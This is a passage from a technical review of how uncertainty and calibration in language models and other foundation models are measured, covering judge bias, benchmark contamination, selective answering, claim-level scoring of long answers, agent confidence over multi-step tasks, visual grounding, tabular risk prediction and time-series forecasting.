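where r is the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and w is the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. Take a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 and a judge that mislabels 5% of answers. If the model gets 80% of the questions right, the observed AUROC is about 0.74. If the model gets 95% right, it is only 0.65, because half of the answers labelled wrong are really right.

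Random errors like these shrink the differences between methods but should not change their order if the sample is large enough. Errors are a more serious problem when they are related to the confidence score.

### How answer length can bias a comparison

Many studies mark an answer right if it shares enough words with a reference answer. One common measure, ROUGE-L F1, combines the fraction of the reference that appears in the answer with the fraction of the answer that appears in the reference. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores 2 × (1 × 1/6) / (1 + 1/6), or about 0.29. Several studies set the cutoff at 0.5, so they would mark this answer wrong.

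Some uncertainty scores also depend on length. For example, the probability of a whole answer tends to fall as the answer gets longer. If a judge marks long answers wrong and those answers get high uncertainty scores, the scores appear to detect errors when both the judge's marks and the scores partly reflect length.

Santilli and colleagues tested how much this matters, using eight uncertainty methods and seven ways of judging correctness. They ran four open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets and asked for answers in one short sentence. Four people also rated each of 450 answers from one model, Qwen2.5 7B, against the reference answer.

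The ranking of the uncertainty methods depended on which judge decided whether an answer was correct. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer did about as well as some of these methods when the judge used word overlap or embeddings, but came last when the judge was a language model. The language-model judges also agreed best with the human raters, and their judgements depended least on answer length.

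This is good evidence against word overlap, including the version Xiao and colleagues used on CoQA, but language-model judges may also be biased. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style could influence both a judge and a method based on stated confidence. They also warn against using the same model as the judge and in the uncertainty method, because its mistakes could then affect both the judgments and the uncertainty estimates.

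### Which questions are in the test

Models make few errors on benchmarks they have nearly mastered, which makes it hard to measure error detection precisely. GPT-5 mini got only about 22 of the 500 CoQA questions wrong. With so few errors, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.05. Repeated sampling raised the model's AUROC from 0.682 to 0.727, a gain of less than one standard error. A larger test would help, as would harder questions like those Hayes and colleagues chose for Pinocchio.

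Easy questions also make poor confidence scores look calibrated. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns about deceptively low ECE, and GPT-4's constant 100% confidence on school mathematics problems is an example.

Public test questions may also be in a model's training data. Say that a model has memorised the answers to 40 of 100 questions, gets them all right and gives them a confidence of 0.9. It gets 42 of the other 60 right and gives them all 0.7. Its AUROC on the benchmark is

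(40 × 18 + 42 × 18 / 2) / (82 × 18) ≈ 0.74

On questions the model hasn't seen, every answer gets a score of 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.5. The benchmark measured how well the score separates memorised questions from new ones, which doesn't help the pharmacist if her questions are new. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing on private questions or ones written after the model's training ended.

### What a user's decision requires

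The pharmacist has to decide which answers to accept, and measures of selective answering match that decision more closely than ECE or AUROC. One is the error rate when a system answers only a set share of questions, choosing those it is most confident about. Another is the largest share it can answer without exceeding a set error rate.

These can differ from the standard scores. For example, suppose two scores rate the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Score A gives 40 of the right answers a value of 1 and the other 60 answers, of which 40 are right, a value of 0.67. Score B gives ten of the wrong answers a value of 0 and the other 90 answers, of which 80 are right, a value of 0.89. Checking an answer costs $20 and catches any error.

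| Measure | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.089 |
| Error rate with 40% answered | 0% | 11.1% |
| Error rate with 90% answered | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Total cost if an error costs $50 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Total cost if an error costs $100 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Total cost if an error costs $500 | $1,200 | $2,000 |

Scores A and B have the same ECE and AUROC, but they are useful for different purposes. Score A finds a group of answers that are safe to accept, while Score B finds a group that are certainly wrong. Under the hospital's 10% error limit, the pharmacist could rely on about 57 answers with Score A and none with Score B. At her own costs, with $100 per error, the two scores are equally good.

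Score B has the better Brier score because that measure gives equal weight to every acceptance threshold from 0 to 1, and Score B leads to smaller losses at every threshold below 0.8. But a user for whom errors are very harmful has a threshold near 1, where Score A is better.

Some studies instead average accuracy over all the shares of questions a system could answer. This average is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), which *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists with AUROC as a typical measure of ranking. It includes many shares that a particular user would never choose. AUARC also rises when the model gets more questions right, even if the confidence score ranks answers no better, so it is suitable for comparing confidence methods only on the same set of answers.

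The error rate at a chosen share will tend to be too low if researchers pick the cutoff on the same answers they use to measure it. They should choose the cutoff on one set of labelled answers and test it on another.

### What studies should report

Some recent studies already report more than one score. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) measures both calibration and discrimination and states that it uses ten bins by default. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) replaces fixed bins with Roelofs and colleagues' estimator.

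The most useful addition would be a public file with one row per answer, containing the question, answer, raw score, correctness label and topic. Other researchers could then recompute any measure with their own bins or error penalties. Where questions must stay private, an identifier could replace the text. The file could then also include the answer's length so that others can test for length bias.

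The paper itself should give the number of right and wrong answers, the AUROC with a confidence interval, and the Brier score split into calibration error and resolution. If it reports an ECE, it should describe the bins and give the ECE that a calibrated model would get from chance alone. It should show calibration before and after fitting the same type of curve to every method, and state how many labels were used. It should also repeat the results for each topic with enough answers.

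For selective answering, it would cover many uses to report the error rate when the model answers 50%, 80% and 95% of questions, or the share of questions it can answer while keeping the error rate within 1%, 5% and 10%. Researchers should also check at least 100 of the judge's labels by hand, including some for the highest-scoring answers, where a small rate of mislabelling can double the apparent number of errors.

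## Do the methods work beyond short answers?

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions with one checkable answer. But the pharmacist may want a full page about a new drug, or an agent that orders stock for her. Some foundation models also produce outputs other than text, such as the location of an object in a photograph, an estimate of a patient's risk or a forecast of next month's demand.

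### Why a long answer needs more than one score

Suppose the model writes a page with 25 claims, each with an 80% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole page is correct is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%. A calibrated whole-page score would be close to zero for almost every page the model writes. The pharmacist would have to check every claim, because the score doesn't show which five or so are probably wrong.

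Measuring agreement between whole answers doesn't help much either. Two pages about the same drug rarely make exactly the same claims, so semantic entropy would usually put five such pages in five separate groups, however accurate they were. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) points out that most existing methods can't be applied directly to the claims in a long text.

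### Scoring each claim

Methods for long answers usually split the answer into claims and score each one. LUQ, a method from 2024, draws several more answers to the same question and uses an entailment model to compare each sentence of the original with each new answer. A later version, LUQ-atomic, compares single claims instead of sentences. If p_e is the probability that a new answer entails the claim and p_c the probability that it contradicts it, LUQ averages p_e / (p_e + p_c) over the new answers. A simpler score averages p_e alone.

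The two scores treat omissions differently. Suppose the page gives 2021 as the year a drug was approved. Three of five new answers agree, one gives 2022 and one doesn't mention the year. The simpler score is about 3/5, or 0.6. For the answer that omits the year, both probabilities are close to zero, so LUQ's ratio could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. If the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01, the ratio would be 0.67 and the claim's LUQ score would be about 0.73.

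Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared these scores with several alternatives in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. Five models wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The researchers drew ten more answers for each question. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and graded each claim against Wikipedia.

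The simpler score ranked claims better than LUQ's ratio for every model on both datasets, which suggests that a claim the model often leaves out is more likely to be false. The table shows the AUROC of the best score that compares a claim or sentence directly with the new answers.

| Model | Claims, biographies | Claims, science and geography | Sentences, biographies | Sentences, science and geography |
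|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.671 | 0.678 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.669 | 0.694 | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.774 | 0.718 | 0.695 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.703 | 0.652 | 0.632 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.672 | 0.716 | 0.626 |

Sentences are harder to score because one sentence can mix true and false claims. Of the more elaborate methods, linking all the claims from all the answers in a graph raised the AUROC by at most 0.01, and turning each claim into a question and asking the model again did much worse. This was partly because many claims don't make good questions. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so correct answers can differ.

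Agreement ranked claims better than the stated confidence in each claim did. Drawing more than five extra answers hardly improved the results, so the pharmacist would need about six requests per page.

She could then check the low-scoring claims or delete them. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, the filter kept about 45 true ones and five false ones. It removed about 23 false ones but also 27 true ones, so checking the doubtful claims would preserve much more of the page than deleting them. Conformal factuality also removes claims, but it uses labelled answers to set a cutoff with an error guarantee.

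The scores are less useful as probabilities, since most had an ECE above 0.1. Also, a true claim may be graded false if it is missing from the Wikipedia article. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) likewise found that current methods had substantial room for improvement on *MUCH*, a benchmark of claims in several languages.

A score for the whole answer is still useful for comparing pages. In the biographies, the average of the simpler claim scores correlated at 0.56 to 0.73 with the share of claims that were true. BERTScore, which measures the similarity of whole answers, did nearly as well, at 0.54 to 0.67. Either could help the pharmacist choose which page to check first, but she needs the claim scores to know where on the page to look.

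### Twenty steps at 98%

An agent is a model that takes actions in sequence, such as searching a database or sending an email, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. If a task takes twenty independent steps and each has a 98% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

Real steps aren't independent. If an agent misreads a drug's name at step two, it may look up the wrong drug, compare the wrong prices and order the wrong box. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

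P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed 98% of the time and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.9604 + 0.0098, or about 97%, compared with 96% for independent steps. Over twenty steps the range is much wider, and the share of runs that succeed can be anywhere from 60% to 98% even if confidence is calibrated at every step. It is 98% if all the failures occur in the same runs, and 60% if no two failures occur in the same run, because the twenty failure rates of 2% then add up to 40%.

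The chance that every step succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded, but an agent that rates its current action doesn't necessarily estimate that conditional chance. Multiplying is also appropriate only if one failed step ruins the task, but many agents can notice a failed search and try again.

Measuring agreement by repeating a whole twenty-step task ten times takes 200 steps, each of which may involve a long prompt. Two runs can also reach the same goal by different routes, so a difference between their actions doesn't show that either is wrong. And if the pharmacist's agent places real orders, ten runs would place ten orders. She could repeat the task safely only in a simulated copy of the ordering system. Alternatively, she could compare several proposed actions before the agent carries one out.

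### Checking an agent's confidence as it works

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 120 papers and tested several black-box signals on real runs. They classified the papers by the source of the uncertainty, the method and the stage of the agent's work. They counted epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as sources and added three that matter for agents: unreliable tools, errors that build up over a run, and claims that one agent accepts from another. Almost no papers on agents appeared before 2024, and the survey found no shared set of runs from different fields for comparing methods.

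In their own tests, Lin and colleagues had agents state at every step their confidence in the current action and a forecast of the probability that the whole task would succeed. They compared the forecast with the final outcome, so they didn't need to label each step. Their measure, TC-ECE, is the ECE of these forecasts, pooled over all the steps of all the runs. They also computed the signed gap at each step, which is the average forecast minus the success rate of the runs that reached that step, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

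The black-box signals were the stated probability of success, a recalibrated version of it, and the running product of the step confidences. The researchers compared these with a baseline that used only the step number. They calculated uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, because forecasts from one run share an outcome and so aren't independent.

In the first test, Qwen2.5 32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for articles, in at most six steps each. The other tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with up to 50 steps per task. Each cell shows the TC-ECE, then the AUROC.

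| Signal | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5 9B | ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of success | 0.125 / 0.591 | 0.209 / 0.533 | 0.650 / 0.293 |
| The same, after isotonic regression | 0.028 / 0.588 | 0.008 / 0.549 | <0.001 / 0.498 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 / 0.630 | 0.193 / 0.732 | 0.093 / 0.662 |
| Step number alone | 0.046 / 0.562 | 0.021 / 0.755 | 0.009 / 0.768 |

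On ALFWorld, counting steps predicted success better than asking the agent for its probability of success. Successful runs tend to finish early, while failing ones continue to the step limit, so a run that is still going at step 40 will probably fail. On HotpotQA, the agent's stated probability ranked runs slightly better than the step count, but the difference could be due to chance.

Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means that its forecasts were usually higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. The signed gaps suggest that this is partly because its average forecast rose from about 0.6 in the first ten steps to more than 0.8 in the last ten, when most of the remaining runs were going to fail. This rise lowers the AUROC when all the steps are pooled. Computing the AUROC separately at each step would show whether Llama's forecasts can distinguish runs that will succeed from runs that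 will fail at the same point.

Recalibrating Llama's forecasts gave a nearly perfect TC-ECE by making them almost constant, which removed any information about which runs would fail.

### Confidence that rises at the wrong time

The signed gaps show errors at individual steps that the pooled TC-ECE misses. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 was underconfident by 0.166 at the first step and overconfident by 0.320 at the sixth. Using one recalibration curve for all the steps cut the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged, because the few late forecasts had little influence on either the curve or the TC-ECE.

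The pattern was stronger on ALFWorld. Qwen3.5's gap went from −0.117 in the first ten steps to +0.420 in the last ten, and Llama's from +0.301 to +0.832. Lin and colleagues also tested a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the HotpotQA questions. It answered more correctly than Qwen2.5 did (71.7% against 65.7%), but its TC-ECE was twice as high, at 0.248, and it was overconfident at every step. Its forecasts still ranked runs better than the step number did, though the step number was no better than chance on such short runs.

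The researchers also used ALFWorld to measure how steps depend on each other. They used a planning program to calculate the distance to the goal after every action, and counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that distance. For Qwen3.5, multiplying the accuracies of the first twenty steps predicted that 49.0% of runs would get through those steps without an error. Actually, 62.2% did, because errors clustered in the same runs.

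Multiplying stated confidence can also err in the opposite direction, by overstating the chance that every step is right. If an agent states 0.95 at each of four independent steps but is right only 80% of the time, the product is 0.81 and the real chance is 0.41, so a gap of 0.15 per step becomes 0.40. Lin and colleagues found the same effect in chains of four unrelated questions, where step ECEs of 0.16 to 0.20 grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the whole chain. In the one condition with measurable dependence between steps, overconfidence at individual steps had about ten times the effect of the dependence.

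Agents also gave little warning of their first mistake. In ALFWorld runs with a mistake, the first came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5 and a fifth for Llama. Both models' stated confidence in that action averaged about 0.85. In about 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been, but no more than 10% succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps the agents used to undo the mistake.

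In these experiments, only small open-weight models did the long tasks, and the stronger Gemini model averaged 2.7 steps per question. Lin and colleagues didn't test a trained calibrator or agreement among repeated runs. They describe one trained calibrator, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which predicts success from features of the whole run. Its developers tested it on eight benchmarks, but nobody has compared it with the signals in these experiments on the same runs.

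Even when a forecast of failure is accurate, the decision to involve a person should also depend on how easily the mistake could be undone. An agent can be equally likely to open the wrong file and to email the wrong patient, but only the first mistake is easy to undo. The pharmacist should therefore have her agent ask before it places an order, whatever confidence it states.

### Finding objects in images

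In visual grounding, a vision-language model finds the object that an instruction describes. Its answer is a point or a box in an image, which a program can compare with the correct region. A robot that mistakes disinfectant for hairspray could cause harm, so it needs to ask for clarification when the model's uncertainty is high.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, estimate confidence from the model's record on similar labelled examples, much as Mbacke and colleagues do for text. They measure three distances between a new case and each labelled one: between the instructions, between text and image, and between the images. The weight of a labelled case is

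w = exp(−10 · (d₁ + d₂ + d₃))

The weight is 0.55 if all three distances are 0.02, and 0.05 if all are 0.1. The weighted cases show how often similar regions were the right object and how reliable the model's choices were. Bayes' rule combines the two into a probability. If there are few close cases, the method reports high epistemic uncertainty.

The scores ranked predictions well. On one test set from RefCOCO, a collection of photographs with descriptions of objects, they raised the AUPRC of the open-weight model Molmo from 69.5 to 80.9. AUPRC is another measure of ranking, here out of 100, and a random ranking's AUPRC depends on the share of positive cases. The scores had to be recalibrated before they were accurate as probabilities. Isotonic regression was the most consistent method for this and hardly changed the ranking.

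Zhang and colleagues also measured agreement by running the models on altered copies of each image and comparing the results. With five copies, agreement still had a higher AUPRC than their own method in all four comparisons (two models on two test sets). Their method needs only one run of the model, though, which matters for a robot that has to react quickly. Combining the two did best, with an AUPRC of 88.3 for Molmo on the same test set.

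Labels from a different kind of image helped less. With labelled examples from RoboRefIt, a robotics dataset, Molmo's AUPRC on that RefCOCO set was 69.3, about the same as with no labels. On a RoboRefIt test set, RefCOCO labels raised Molmo's AUPRC from 44.4 to 53.2, while RoboRefIt's own labels raised it to 66.6. Labels from a different setting did little harm, but a user who wants the full benefit needs labels from her own.

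### Predicting risk from tables

A tabular foundation model takes a table of past cases and returns a probability for each new one. Researchers can compare these probabilities with what happened, without a judge to decide whether a text is right. But a single patient either has the event or doesn't, so real data never show whether a predicted risk of 20% was correct for that patient.

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) avoided this problem by using simulated patients whose true risks he set. In a preregistered study, he compared TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2 with a form of logistic regression designed for rare events. He measured the average distance between predicted and true risk in 48 main scenarios, which differed in the number of past patients, how common the event was and how risk depended on the patients' characteristics.

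TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 each matched the regression in 44 of the 48 scenarios. They did better only with 200 past patients and a 3% event rate. TabICLv2 did worse than the regression in four scenarios, all with 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, where it predicted risks that were too low. Part of TabICLv2's error came from its built-in temperature of 0.9. Raising it to 1.0 roughly halved the error in tests with 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate.

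Even with 3,000 patients, TabPFN-3.5, Mitra-v2 and the regression met Ebrahim's basic standard of calibration in only 35% to 50% of simulations when the event rate was 3%. On real clinical data, no model stayed calibrated when the event rate differed between populations, but recalibrating on 500 local patients largely fixed this.

In one scenario with a 10% event rate, recalibrating on 100 patients raised TabPFN-3.5's average error from 0.015 to 0.035. At that rate, 100 patients include only about ten events, so the fitted curve added more error than it removed. Pinocchio benefited from 100 labels because its errors on new models were far larger. Users should therefore test a correction on separate labelled cases before adopting it, especially if the original scores already had small errors.

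Tabular models may have a clearer advantage over weaker baselines. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), TabPFN classified images, texts and audio clips from their embeddings, with an ECE 2.1 to 5.3 times lower than the average of the other classifiers. Temperature scaling reduced the others' ECE to about TabPFN's original level, so a simple correction could provide much of that advantage. Temperature scaling also improved TabPFN, which then had the lowest ECE of all.

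### Forecasting a series

A time-series foundation model forecasts future values from past ones and usually returns quantiles. If its 90% quantile for tomorrow's demand is 40 boxes, then demand should be 40 or lower on 90% of such days.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that five of these models were consistently better calibrated than the baselines and were not generally over- or underconfident. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) found more variation among six models. Those that read a series in short segments, called patches, were accurate but had calibration problems when they forecast far ahead, while models with a recurrent design called xLSTM stayed well calibrated.

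An average over the whole forecast can hide such problems, as it did for agents, because a quantile that is too high for tomorrow can offset one that is too low for next week. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves that the pooled error is never larger than the average of the errors at each distance. It also recommends a stricter check, which compares forecasts that predict similar values.

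The same study fitted isotonic regression to the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested it on the later ones. Calibration improved for 62% of the model-dataset combinations, mostly where it had been worst. It did not improve for the other 38%, which is another reason to test a correction before using it.

### Which results carry over

Checking agreement between repeated answers works for long texts if the user compares claims instead of whole answers, and it also works for objects in images. It still can't expose a false claim that the model makes every time. Its value for agents is largely unknown because Lin and colleagues' tests used single runs.

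These results most weaken the view that a model can report its own confidence. Stated confidence ranked claims less well than agreement did, and on long agent tasks it did worse than a step counter. No test here covers a current flagship model on tasks of 50 steps, so the result may not hold for the agents companies now use.

Learning from labelled outcomes looks more promising beyond short answers, since it improved rankings in visual grounding and calibration in clinical prediction. But a correction for an agent should account for the step number, and one for a forecast should account for the forecast horizon. Pinocchio uses only the first 800 characters of an answer, so its results provide little evidence about errors later in a long answer.

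Error guarantees are harder to apply within an agent's run, because each step depends on the earlier ones and the steps aren't exchangeable. Whole runs can be exchangeable if the tasks come from the same source and the agent stays the same, so a user could calibrate one score per run. Hidden-state probes can find errors in programs, but Lin and colleagues report that researchers have rarely used them to judge an agent's actions.

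A company that already uses agents could fill part of this gap with data from its own runs. TC-ECE needs only the forecasts an agent made during each run and whether the task succeeded, so the company could ask the agent for a forecast at every step and record the outcome. After a few hundred completed runs, it would know whether the agent's confidence predicts success better than the number of steps taken.
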